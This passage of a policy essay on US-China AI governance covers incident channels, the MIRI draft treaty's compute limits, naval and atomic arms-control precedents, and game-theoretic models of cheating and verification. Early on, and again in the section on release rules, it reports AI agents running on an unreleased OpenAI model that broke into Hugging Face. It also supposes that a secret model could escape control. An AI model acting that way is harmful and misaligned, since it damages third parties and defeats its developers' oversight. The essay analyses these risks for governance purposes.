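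Under the same assumptions, the probability of an attack rises to 80% without notice, even if American officials have simply not heard about the problem. Officials can easily learn of a problem late. The agents attacked Hugging Face on 11–13 July, but OpenAI found only on 20 July that they were probably its own, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). This risk alone would justify a quick acknowledgement that officials are still checking.

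### Do talks build trust or replace commitments?

Supporters of talks think modest exchanges can make later agreements possible. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the easiest way to start is for each country to describe the risks it sees and what it can do about them at home. Officials would learn whom to call and which words the other side uses differently. Some Cold War evidence supports this view. The hotline came before a duty to report nuclear accidents, and the naval agreement gave officers an annual meeting to raise complaints. But fear of nuclear war could have produced all these agreements without one leading to the next.

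Sceptics worry that leaders will present a dialogue as an achievement and feel less pressure to accept limits. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to evaluate models, set thresholds and follow through, support from leaders produces "a channel rather than a process". A related criticism from Tsinghua University is that strategic competition may overshadow the dialogue unless both governments align their policies with their stated aims. The Geneva talks were a disappointing precedent, since they led to no regular meetings.

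The sceptics are right that talks are poor evidence of restraint, but this dialogue is probably not displacing a stronger agreement for now. Kyle Chan of Brookings considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", and Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship can support. The sceptics' objection would be much stronger if both governments were ready to discuss a limit on training and one used the dialogue to delay it.

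The number of meetings would be a weaker test of the talks than whether the governments define an incident, require companies to report incidents, practise using the channel, and then use it to report an embarrassing incident of their own. They could take the first three steps within a year if they wanted to. The fourth depends on events, but if a government reported only other people's accidents, its rival would learn to ignore the channel.

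The incident channel also has to stay open when the two governments quarrel over something else. In August 2022 China cancelled maritime safety talks with the United States in protest at House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. In February 2023 it declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The AI dialogue is especially vulnerable to such interruptions because the officials who lead it also negotiate on trade. The two governments could therefore assign the channel to permanent technical staff, test it every week, and agree in writing to keep it open when either side suspends the dialogue.

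## Choosing what to promise and in what legal form

An incident channel helps after something has gone wrong. To make accidents less likely, governments would have to promise something about how developers build, test or release frontier AI. These promises range from ones that would barely constrain a state to ones that would hand its laboratories to an international body. Legal form also matters, because negotiators can write the same limit with or without an exemption for security, and with or without a body that can change it later.

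### Five obligations, from lightest to heaviest

Common testing standards limit a state's freedom the least. If American and Chinese laboratories used the same tests to measure a model's ability to help build biological weapons, each government could understand the other's results without promising to act on them. States would probably disagree over whose tests become the standard. Progress could also be slow. The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* recounts how UN talks on cyberattacks began in 2004, produced eleven voluntary norms in 2015, and later moved to a permanent forum whose results are still non-binding.

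A state that agrees to mandatory national testing can no longer let its companies release untested models. But its own regulator runs the tests and decides what counts as a pass, so no outsider gains authority. The American government would probably still object, because it prefers voluntary promises like those in the White House accord of September 2026, in which companies pledged internal monitoring and outside auditors.

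Other governments could pressure American companies without the US government's consent. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr for middle powers, meaning states with economic or diplomatic weight but no leading frontier developer. These states would admit AI companies to their combined markets only if the companies accepted pre-deployment testing and independent audits.

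A rule that applies only when a model is released would miss some of the danger. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July ran on a model that OpenAI was still testing, as The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* notes. To cover such cases, the law would also have to regulate how companies test and use models internally.

A limit on training compute restricts which models companies may build, including models they never release. National regulators can enforce the limit, and how strict it is depends mostly on how high negotiators set it.

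The two leading powers would also disagree about whether the ceiling should be equal. The United States would lose more from an equal ceiling, because China could catch up to it, and China would lose more from a ratio that preserved the American lead. In *China's maritime playbook for AI*, Browne (2026) saw no prospect of an arms control agreement on powerful models because he expected China to regard one as containment. He wrote before the September summit, but neither government has since announced anything that contradicts him.

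A halt would rule out more capable systems, usually until scientists know how to control them. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argued in Persuasion in June 2026 for a ban on superintelligence, by which he means AI vastly more capable than humans. Each country's own regulators would enforce the ban at home, and members could use export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation against outsiders who tried to break it. Miotti admits that there is "minimal appetite in Washington for international cooperation". Each state would still have to give up any wealth or military power the banned systems might have brought, and a government that doubts the danger has little reason to do that.

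International ownership takes the most control from states, because a common body would hold the equipment and decide how to use it. The host state would lose the final decision even over work it considered harmless, and companies would lose their property.

This order reflects how much sovereignty each promise takes from a state, which is a poor guide to how much the promise would change what states do. A halt to frontier AI development that each state enforced on its own could change far more than an international agency with weak standards.

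### The MIRI draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation, has produced one of the most detailed plans for a halt. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty of fifteen articles because they think superintelligence built with present methods could lead to human extinction. They designed the institutions from the start, whereas an earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), left the creation of an enforcement agency to later negotiations.

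Article I forbids parties to develop superintelligence or to let anyone in their territory do so. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), parties need not enforce the ban on outsiders but must assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures by others.

Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a model for that, so the draft treats any unauthorised training beyond its compute limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended.

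Article IV sets the limits. "Post-training" means further training of an existing model.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approved techniques only, written consent from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited, with the same exceptions |

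These limits are very low. Ten thousand chips running for 100 days, the example in the first section, would use 35 times the compute at which the ban starts. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP.

Scher and colleagues chose low compute limits partly because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it. They also cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP to train today would take only 10^24 in three years, so a fixed limit would allow increasingly capable models.

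Article VIII of the draft treaty would restrict research into better training methods, training spread across many sites, and more efficient AI chips. Parties could not fund, teach or publish the prohibited work. Universities and chip designers would have strong reasons to object, and US courts might too. The draft's main precedent is a US law that makes some nuclear information secret as soon as someone produces it, even without government involvement. The Supreme Court has never decided whether that is constitutional.

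Under Article V, each party would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared facility and register its chips. It would have to update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. At half speed in a low-precision format, they perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. They would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but need two years to reach 10^24, so a prohibited run on undeclared chips would be slow.

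Companies could keep their chips and continue running existing models under supervision. Article VI would also require monitoring of chip factories and normally bar sales to states outside the agreement. The sales ban would give states a reason to join, though those that depend on imported chips may feel they have little choice.

Under Article III, an Executive Council would govern the agreement. Its first members would be the United States and China, and both would have to agree to any decision. In an emergency, a technical body could change a compute threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

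This structure protects the two powers from new rules they dislike. But because a monitored run needs the consent of both countries' inspectors, an American start-up would need a Chinese official's signature to train a fairly small model. That requirement would conflict sharply with the position Kratsios took at the UN.

Other states would give up still more. Under Article XIV, the Council could amend the treaty for everyone. Unless a treaty provides otherwise, an amendment binds only the states that accept it. This treaty does provide otherwise, so a country that joined would consent in advance to rules that the United States and China might write later. The Tribune already complains of a "duopoly" over a simple warning channel, and this Council would be much more powerful.

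The draft's most useful idea about sovereignty is an arrangement that could bring Taiwanese chip factories under the rules without asking China to recognise Taiwan as a state. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Scher and colleagues suggest something similar for AI.

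They acknowledge that their treaty would mean giving up beneficial AI, ending the American lead and hurting industry and financial markets. They also accept that inspectors might leak secrets and that a government could abuse its new powers over chips and researchers. But they expect that a halt would reduce the risks of misuse, war and mass unemployment as well as extinction. A reader who puts the risk of extinction near zero will probably think the treaty gives up far too much.

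The draft may also be becoming outdated. It lets people keep using existing models because, in August 2025, those models did not obviously help much with building better ones. If newer models do help, governments would also have to control how people use them, which Scher and colleagues expect to require more invasive measures.

They concede that governments don't yet have the will to sign such a treaty, so they outline a slower route. The United States and China would start by making joint declarations and tracking chips. The two countries would then exchange confidential reports and give advance notice of large training runs, and only then negotiate limits. Earlier arms control suggests that negotiating limits could be demanding.

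### Atomic energy in 1946 and battleships in 1922

In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage every atomic activity that could endanger world security, and would license and inspect the rest. States that broke the rules would face punishment, and permanent members of the Security Council could not veto the punishment. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the system was working.

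Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to make its concessions first, admitting foreign inspectors and managers while the Americans still had their bombs. It also expected the United States and its friends to have a majority in the new authority. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed banning and destroying the weapons first and insisted on keeping the veto. The Commission backed the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. A milder plan might have failed too, since the Soviet Union had already started a bomb programme. It tested its own bomb in 1949.

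The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required much less control and achieved a real limit. The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons of capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. Japan could have 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The treaty created no international authority and gave nobody a right to inspect foreign shipyards. As Scher and colleagues note, the parties exchanged inventories and listed by name the ships they would scrap. Japan had wanted a higher ratio but accepted this one along with a promise by the United States and Britain not to build new fortified bases in much of the western Pacific.

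The agreement was probably deep, because the three largest navies had been planning or building many more battleships. But those ships were very expensive, and legislatures might have cancelled some of them even without a treaty.

Negotiators had failed to limit the number of smaller warships. A cruiser could displace up to 10,000 tons and carry 8-inch guns, but a navy could build as many as it liked, so competition moved to cruisers close to that size. The United States, Britain and Japan did not limit their cruiser fleets until 1930. Many Japanese officers resented Japan's lower ratio. Japan gave notice of withdrawal in December 1934, and the Washington treaty lapsed at the end of 1936.

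The naval model has better prospects for AI than the atomic one. Under it, states limit something countable and each keeps control of its own forces. Compute is the obvious thing to count, but it is a less reliable measure than tonnage, because AI developers are thought to need only about a third as much of it each year to achieve the same result. Shipbuilders could not reduce the steel needed for a given battleship at that rate.

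Competition would also move into whatever the limit left out, such as post-training or better algorithms. Scher and colleagues try to restrict these activities in advance, which is much of the reason their draft interferes so deeply in laboratories. A shorter treaty would leave more ways around the limit but would be easier to sign. Negotiators could reduce the problem by agreeing to review every year which activities are limited.

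A fixed ratio would write China's lower rank into law, as one did Japan's in 1922. Japan received a promise about bases in exchange. A comparable offer to China might be to relax some chip export controls, but this would speed up Chinese AI unless the limit on training was already working.

### Three devices that protect sovereignty

**Nationally chosen pledges.** The 2015 Paris Agreement sets a common goal of keeping global warming well below 2°C but lets each state decide what to contribute. Each state must submit a new pledge every five years, and each pledge should go further than the last. A state must take domestic measures towards its pledge but has no legal duty to reach it. A committee can offer help to states that fall behind but cannot punish them. Nearly every country joined on these terms, but UN assessments have repeatedly found that their combined pledges fall short of the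 goal.

For AI, this device would remove most of an agreement's depth. A government whose largest planned training run was 10^27 FLOP could pledge never to exceed 2 × 10^27 and keep that pledge without changing its plans. Pledges could still be a useful first step if every government stated its plans in the same units, because negotiators would then have an estimate of what each would do without an agreement, which is otherwise hard to obtain.

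**Security exemptions.** The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, is a binding treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. El Espectador's *ONU da alerta roja por uso de IA* reported in September 2026 that the EU had ratified it that May, but that it still needed more ratifications to enter into force. Parties need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security, although other international law still applies to those activities. The treaty entirely excludes national defence, as well as most research and development on systems not yet available for use.

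These exclusions do limited damage to a treaty mostly about how governments and companies use AI on people, but they would make an agreement on frontier training almost useless. Almost any large model has military uses, so a government could label its most important training run a security project. The research exclusion would exempt most other runs, since all training takes place before release.

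Article VII of the MIRI draft would protect secrets at sensitive facilities by using more automated monitoring and fewer visits by foreign inspectors, while still applying the limit on training. This weakens an agreement less than exempting the facilities from the limit, so a negotiator who cannot avoid an exemption should try to confine it to a method of inspection.

An agreement can include a clause that denies an organisation the power to give governments orders. During negotiations on the World Health Organization's (WHO) Pandemic Agreement, critics claimed that WHO would be able to impose lockdowns. Governments therefore included a clause in the final text, adopted in May 2025, stating that nothing in the agreement lets WHO officials direct national laws or policies. The clause names travel bans, vaccination mandates and lockdowns as measures that WHO may not require.

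Such a clause reduces a treaty's depth less than either of the other devices, because states can still bind themselves to strict duties in the text. It addresses the American complaint about global governance in almost the same words. But it may not be enough to persuade a reluctant government to join, since the United States, which had announced that it would leave the WHO, stayed out of the Pandemic Agreement despite the clause.

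This device makes the agreement slower to update. If no organisation can change a compute limit, the parties have to renegotiate it whenever algorithms improve. They could instead write a schedule of reductions into the treaty. For example, a limit of 10^26 FLOP that fell by a factor of three each year would reach about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP after two years, without anyone ordering the change. If algorithms improved faster or slower than expected, the schedule would be wrong, so the parties would also need a way to change it by agreement.

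### Which legal route

*How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) argues that company leaders' warnings about AI justify urgent international legal action. That urgency affects which legal instrument governments should choose. In the United States, a formal treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate, which would be very hard to get for strict limits on an industry that many senators want to protect. A president can conclude some agreements with a simple majority in both houses of Congress, as happened with the first SALT agreement on missile launchers in 1972, or on executive authority alone. These agreements can be as binding as treaties under international law, but Congress may still have to pass a law before the government can restrict private companies.

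A political pledge is faster still, and governments could use one for common tests. It is a poor choice for a compute limit, because companies would be giving up large investments based on a promise that the next president could drop without breaking international law.

The American law professors Craig Martin and Michael Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that restraint on frontier development is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Whether it is depends on what each side would gain by cheating. Martin and Kelly argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain development and deployment in ways that others can verify and independent auditors can check.

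Rules about process are practical because an auditor can check whether a test took place much more easily than whether a model is safe. A national law could, for example, require developers to test a model at fixed points during training, record the results, and show the records to an auditor. But the law would have little depth unless a bad result stopped the training. The agreement would therefore have to name the official who can order a stop, and giving that power to a foreign auditor would revive the dispute over outside control.

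States could also agree on liability rules. Silja Vöneky, an international lawyer at Freiburg, wants clear rules on whether a company, a state or both must pay when AI causes serious harm across borders, according to Sonntagsblatt's *KI-Rechtsexpertin Silja Vöneky*. Each state could then choose its own precautions, but compensation would mean little after a very large catastrophe. Vöneky also thinks lawyers can turn almost any agreed goal into fairly watertight rules, but that political will is missing.

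She is probably right, which is a reason not to put everything into one treaty. The Indian Express recommends several layers: binding national law where frontier laboratories operate, agreed capability thresholds that trigger tests, and international verification only for the most capable systems. With separate instruments, a failed negotiation over compute would not delay the testing rules.

A sensible first package for the United States and China would combine common tests with a binding duty on each state to require them, including for models that companies use only internally. It should include a clause denying any organisation the power to give orders, and it should not include a general exemption for security. A compute limit could follow in a separate agreement once both sides had declared their chips and planned training runs. The depths in the table are rough judgements that assume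 the parties comply.

| Obligation | Sovereignty cost | Expected depth |
|---|---|---|
| Common testing standards | Almost none, since each state decides whether to use the results | Very low alone, but other rules depend on them |
| Mandatory national testing | The freedom to permit untested models, while the national regulator keeps the final say | Low to moderate, and higher if a failed test stops release or internal use |
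| Limit on training compute | The freedom to let companies build larger models, plus some disclosure about chips | Anywhere from zero to high, depending on the number and on what it leaves out |
| Halt on more capable systems | Control over the direction of research and industry, and probably extensive foreign monitoring | Very high |
| International ownership | Final authority over the technology and the facilities that produce it | Potentially the highest, but the leading states are very unlikely to accept it |

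## Testing whether states would gain by keeping the promise

A limit on AI training would have to be self-enforcing, as Slantchev thinks the Concert of Europe was. Whether the United States and China would keep it depends on what a government would gain by cheating in secret, how soon the other side would find out, and how much the cheater would lose afterwards. A small model can show how these factors combine, using illustrative numbers because nobody can measure the real payoffs.

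### A two-state model

Suppose two states agree to limit training. Each month, a state receives one of three payoffs:

- c if both states keep the limit
- d if it cheats and the other state has not noticed
- p if both race openly

The model assumes d > c > p, so cheating is tempting, but both states prefer mutual restraint to a race. L is the detection lag in months. Once the victim discovers the violation, both states race permanently.

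The last input is δ (delta), the weight a government gives to next month's payoff relative to this month's. At δ = 0.95, a payoff a year away counts for 54% of its present value, and at δ = 0.85 it counts for 14%. δ can be low even when leaders are patient. If there is a 5% chance each month that a new government or a new technology will make the agreement irrelevant, a perfectly patient government should still use δ = 0.95.

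The condition for compliance follows in five steps:

1. Keeping the limit forever is worth c + cδ + cδ² + …, which adds up to c/(1 − δ).
2. Cheating pays d for L months, which is worth d(1 − δ^L)/(1 − δ).
3. The race that follows pays p every month but starts L months from now, so it is worth pδ^L/(1 − δ).
4. A government complies if keeping the limit is worth at least as much as cheating and then racing. Multiplying everything by (1 − δ) gives c ≥ d(1 − δ^L) + pδ^L.
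5. Rearranging gives **δ^L ≥ (d − c)/(d − p)**.

The left side is the weight of the punishment, which shrinks the longer cheating goes undiscovered. The right side compares a state's monthly gain from cheating with its monthly loss once the race begins.

With c = 3, d = 5 and p = 1, the right side is 0.5. At δ = 0.95, the lag before discovery can be up to 13 months. Keeping the limit is worth 60, while cheating is worth 58.9 if discovery takes 13 months and 61.0 if it takes 14. At δ = 0.85, the lag can be at most 4 months. The table shows how the longest tolerable lag changes with the payoffs.

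| Case | c, d, p | (d − c)/(d − p) | Longest lag at δ = 0.95 | Longest lag at δ = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 3, 5, 1 | 0.50 | 13 months | 4 months |
| Cheating pays more | 3, 9, 1 | 0.75 | 5 months | 1 month |
| The race is worse | 3, 5, −3 | 0.25 | 27 months | 8 months |
| The race is almost as good as restraint | 3, 5, 2.5 | 0.80 | 4 months | 1 month |

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, derives essentially the same condition, but his lag also includes the time the victim needs to respond. In the starting case at δ = 0.95, a state would gain by cheating if inspectors found the violation after 10 months and their government spent another 4 debating what to do.

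The threat of a permanent race is not very believable. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, points out that both states would be tempted to renegotiate after a breach, since both would do better by restarting the agreement. He considers a milder strategy called Getting-Even, in which the cheater returns to restraint and the victim defects until it has defected as often as the cheater did. The victim has no reason to skip this punishment, because it gains by defecting. Fearon uses the permanent race only for convenience and says that none of his substantive results depends critically on it.

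### When a lead cannot be undone

The model assumes that the victim can rejoin the race on equal terms. Fearon notes that this assumption fails in some civil wars, where one breach by the faction in power can destroy its opponents or weaken them permanently. It would also fail for AI if m months of secret training gave a state a lead its rival could never close.

In that case the cheater would still receive 5 a month after discovery. Cheating would be worth 100 and compliance 60 at δ = 0.95, and 500 and 300 at δ = 0.99. A more patient government would be more tempted to cheat, because it places more value on a permanent lead. Discovery therefore has to come sooner than m, however patient the parties are. In the starting case, a government with δ = 0.99 would still comply with a lag of 68 months, but if m is 6, the other side has to discover the cheating and respond before the end of the sixth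 month.

Nobody knows how large m is, or whether a permanent lead is possible. Suppose a government assigns probability q to its lead being permanent by the time its cheating is discovered. In the starting case, the right side of the condition rises from 0.5 to 0.5/(1 − q). If q is 25%, the longest tolerable lag at δ = 0.95 falls from 13 months to 7. If q is 50% or more, the government cheats however patient it is. Because the government acts on what it believes, a mistaken belief that the lead will last is as dangerous to the agreement as a correct one.

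### How far apart the United States and China are

According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

Benchmark scores can make the gap look much smaller. Caixin Global (2026) reports Stanford's finding that the best American and Chinese models were 2.7% apart. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on the LiveBench tests and an Anthropic model scored 83.4. But Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the best American model recently scored 65 on the firm Artificial Analysis's index and the best Chinese model scored 47. Artificial Analysis had just changed its method, which accounts for some of that difference.

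Estimates in months also depend on the method. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and many of which are Chinese, have trailed the best closed models by four months on average. The average gap on its capabilities index was 8 points. But it also finds that the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, and at that rate an 8-point rise would take almost seven months. Models arrive in jumps, so an analyst can compare the follower with the frontier model just above or just below it, or fit smooth lines through both series. The pseudonymous commentator scaling01 prefers the smooth lines in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

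Most of the recent estimates put the gap at three to nine months. In September, Mozilla put open-weight models three to six months behind. Tom's Hardware suggests the gap could grow to nine months because American developers have made their models harder to copy and the United States has tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies.

If the United States stopped advancing its AI under an agreement while China secretly continued at its old pace, China would roughly catch up after seven months. American officials would want to detect the cheating well before then. A hidden programme would probably move more slowly because it would have to conceal its chips, and at half speed it would need 14 months to catch up. If the United States cheated for seven months instead, its lead would double to about 14 months.

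Chinese developers have already recovered from a gap that large, which is some evidence that a 14-month lead need not be permanent. The rankings also change quickly. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world in July and ninth by September.

But followers may have caught up partly by studying models the leaders released. In September, three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of distillation, or extracting capabilities from American models, though several leading Chinese laboratories deny relying on it. A secret model would give a rival much less to copy. If AI systems also speed up AI research, a lead might start to grow by itself, and past recoveries would be a poor guide to whether followers could catch up again.

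### Why the leader and the follower want different terms

The leading state expects to do fairly well in an open race and the follower expects to do badly, so in the model p is 2.5 for the leader and 0 for the follower, with c = 3 and d = 5 for both. At δ = 0.95, the leader complies only if its cheating would be detected within 4 months, whereas the follower would comply even if detection took 17 months. The agreement therefore needs faster detection of American cheating than of Chinese cheating, although debate in Washington is mostly about the latter.

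Unequal terms could make the agreement more durable. If mutual restraint were worth 3.5 to the leader and 2.5 to the follower, perhaps because the leader had a higher compute ceiling, the longest tolerable lags would become 9 and 13 months. Fearon similarly finds that a state that would lose little without an agreement will keep only one that favours it, while a weaker state will accept worse terms. Between equally strong states, equal terms are the easiest to enforce. These results concern incentives, and a Chinese government that found the ratio humiliating would in effect place a lower value on c.

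A larger American lead would make it safer for the United States to pause, but it would also make the race more attractive. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, so they should keep their lead as large as possible. In the model, however, the United States would have no reason to sign once p reached 3.

In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian doubts that any lead would be enough. She asked people in Washington how far ahead was far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. In her view, fear of losing to China makes Americans overrate selective evidence of Chinese strength, including in areas that matter little to frontier AI. If she is right, tighter export controls alone will not make American officials willing to accept a limit.

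### The relative-gains objection

Some realist scholars, who see international politics mainly as a struggle for power and security, argue that a government may refuse a deal that benefits both sides because its rival would gain more. The rival could later use its extra strength to make threats or demand concessions. In AI, a state that is behind might use a limit on development to catch up and then press its advantage, or a state that is ahead might use one to secure its lead.

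Fearon replies that relative gains block an agreement only if the stronger side cannot commit not to exploit its new strength and the parties cannot divide the benefits in a way that preserves the present balance. If a limit would help China more, negotiators could give the United States a higher ceiling or some other compensation until neither side gained ground. Joseph Grieco, the political scientist who made the objection influential, considers it implausible that states could routinely do this. But he studied trade disputes between the United States and Europe, and Fearon finds little evidence in them that governments feared military threats or economic extortion.

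The objection is stronger for AI because frontier models have direct military uses. Compensation is also harder to calculate when one measure puts the two countries 3% apart and another puts them seven months apart, since terms that preserve the balance on one measure would shift it on the other. Both problems make an agreement harder to reach, but it would be impossible only if both governments cared only about their rank, because every gain for one would then be a loss for the other.

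### A long future makes bargaining harder

States have to agree on terms before they can enforce them. Fearon argues that patience helps with enforcement but can make it harder to reach an agreement, because a government that expects the agreement to last has more reason to hold out for better terms.

Suppose an AI agreement could take two forms. Each pays one state 3.5 a month and the other 2.5, and until they agree both receive the racing payoff of 1. At δ = 0.85, a state that was sure its rival would eventually give in would wait up to 3 months for 3.5 rather than accept 2.5 now. It would wait up to 9 months at δ = 0.95 and 50 months at δ = 0.99. States patient enough to tolerate a detection lag of 68 months could therefore also keep racing for four years while each waited for the other to concede.

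Fearon sees this in the early Cold War. Washington and Moscow had good reason to expect to deal with each other for decades, which should have helped them cooperate, yet the arms race went on. In June 1955 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that this gave the United States bargaining power that "should not be cheaply relinquished". Even after satellites made it possible to count missiles without inspectors on the ground, the two sides quarrelled about which missiles to count and how many each could have.

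The political scientist Matthew Evangelista concludes instead that most American officials in the 1950s preferred the arms race to any agreement the Soviet Union might have accepted. Both readings fit much of the same evidence, and Fearon calls his assessment preliminary. His model also allows only two versions of the agreement. If states can propose any compromise, bargaining theory does not clearly predict how long they will take to agree.

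A long standoff over AI is still possible. American officials could reason about chips as Dulles did about weapons, while Chinese officials could wait for domestic chips to improve their position. A shorter agreement might end such a standoff, though better inspection would not. In Fearon's model, states settle sooner when they would have less time to benefit from the better terms they are holding out for. Deadlines sometimes help too. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, governments made the decisive concessions in May 1967, just before the American negotiators' authority expired. But in trade talks over the following decades, the United States and the European Community let several deadlines pass while each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies.

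### Adding more states

With many states, a government may gain more by never joining than by joining and cheating. Barrett studies this with a simple model of identical states. Suppose there are ten states, and each one that restrains itself gives up 5 but adds 2 to every state's payoff, including its own.

A state acting alone would have a net loss of 3, so it would not restrain itself. Two states acting together would each gain 4 and give up 5, which is still a loss. With three members, each gains 6 and gives up 5, for a net gain of 1. If one of the three left, the other two would stop restraining themselves and the leaver's net gain would fall from 1 to 0, so all three stay. No outsider wants to join, because an outsider already gains 6 without giving up anything, while a fourth member would gain 8 and give up 5, for a net gain of only 3.

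The stable coalition therefore has three members. Together they gain 3 and the seven outsiders gain 42, for a total of 45. If all ten states restrained themselves, each would gain 15, for a total of 150.

In this model, the coalition is smallest when the world would gain most from cooperation. If each restraining state added only 0.6 to everyone's payoff, restraint would be worthwhile only if at least nine of the ten states took part. A coalition of nine would be stable, and the states' combined payoff would be 9 out of a possible 10. The larger benefit produced a small coalition because three members were enough to make restraint worthwhile, and the other states could benefit without contributing.

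Barrett assumes here that members always keep their word, as the Chayeses expect. The agreement still falls far short, so deterring states from staying out can be a bigger problem than punishing members who cheat. Both the Chayeses and Downs and colleagues concentrate on what states do after they sign, and so give less attention to whether states join at all.

Real agreements are often much larger than the model predicts. Harstad, in *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*, notes that international environmental agreements have 25 members on average, and more than three quarters have over five. Some of these may be shallow agreements, which attract members because they require little of them. Barrett himself expects trade sanctions to support larger coalitions and says they deterred states from staying outside the Montreal Protocol. Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and International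 Environmental Agreements*, point out that the prediction of small coalitions has rested on particular algebraic examples.

Almost all the useful restraint on frontier AI would come from the United States and China, so the assumption that all states are alike fits this case badly. This favours a small coalition like the concert, and in Barrett's repeated model two sufficiently patient states can always sustain full cooperation. But if the two limited themselves and developers in a third country caught up, that country would enjoy the extra safety without restraining its own developers, and both members would have less reason to continue. Restricting chip sales to outsiders could reduce the temptation to free-ride, much as trade sanctions did for the Montreal Protocol.

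### What the models leave out

These models treat each state as a single decision-maker, but a company could benefit from a secret training run while its government suffered the consequences. The government could deter the company with domestic penalties. In the starting case, a penalty that cut the company's monthly gain from 5 to below 3 would remove the temptation to cheat even if the other country never found out.

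Domestic politics affects both patience and bargaining. Suppose a leader has 24 months left in office, counts them all equally and ignores what happens afterwards. Compliance in the starting case yields 72, but cheating for 13 months and then racing for 11 yields 76. Cheating that begins in the last year of the term and takes 13 months to discover would bring this leader no punishment. Fearon adds that leaders have to build a consensus among their own agencies and interest groups, which can make each new offer difficult to make. An opportunity to agree may pass while officials on one side are still arguing with one another.

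The models also assume that the two governments know the payoffs, but the governments may disagree about how dangerous frontier AI is. Suppose racing brings benefits of 4 a month but carries a monthly risk of a catastrophe that would mean a loss of 300. A government that puts the risk at 1% values the race at 4 − 3, or 1, as in the starting case. One that puts it at 0.2% values the race at 3.4, which is more than the 3 it would get from restraint, so it would not sign even if inspectors could detect every violation immediately.

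Fear can also remove the temptation to cheat. If a government believes its own secret model could escape its control, d may fall below c, and the government would keep the limit without any threat of punishment. Evidence about the danger could therefore strengthen an agreement as much as faster detection would, provided both governments believed it.

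## Checking compliance without exposing state secrets

A government that fears secret AI training will ask for inspections, but its rival may refuse them even if it is not training in secret. Inspectors who can find a hidden training run could also learn how good a country's models are, how to steal them, or where its data centres are vulnerable to attack. An agreement needs checks that detect cheating soon enough to deter it without exposing this information.

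### Why an honest state may refuse inspectors

Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that this tension between transparency and security is the main obstacle to arms control. Under an agreement that depends on inspection, inspectors must have a high enough chance of discovering cheating to deter it, but they must learn so little else that their own government would rather keep the agreement than use the information in a war or an arms race. If no level of access meets both conditions, the states will not reach a deal.

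Their model shows how much inspection is enough. Let λ be the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given month, G the gain from success, k the monthly cost of the programme, and S the benefit of the agreement, which the cheater loses if the programme succeeds or inspectors find it. τ is the monthly chance that inspectors find a programme that has not yet succeeded. Leaving out the slight discount for waiting a month, a state complies if

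**k + S[λ + τ(1 − λ)] ≥ λG**

Suppose G is 50, S is 10 and k is 1. If the programme's monthly chance of success (λ) is 10%, inspectors need a 33% chance of finding it each month. If λ is 20%, they need an 88% chance. A host that can safely allow only enough access to give inspectors a 60% chance could therefore make a deal when λ is 10%, but not when it is 20%.

Some agreements need no inspectors. The naval treaties between the world wars worked without them because battleships took years to build and spies could see them under construction. The first SALT agreement relied on satellites to count missile silos. But the same governments that limited battleships failed to limit air forces, because factories that made civilian aircraft could quickly switch to bombers. Inspections could have helped, as the Allies had shown when they supervised German disarmament in the 1920s. Britain opposed inspections,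 partly because they would have revealed how small its military stocks were.

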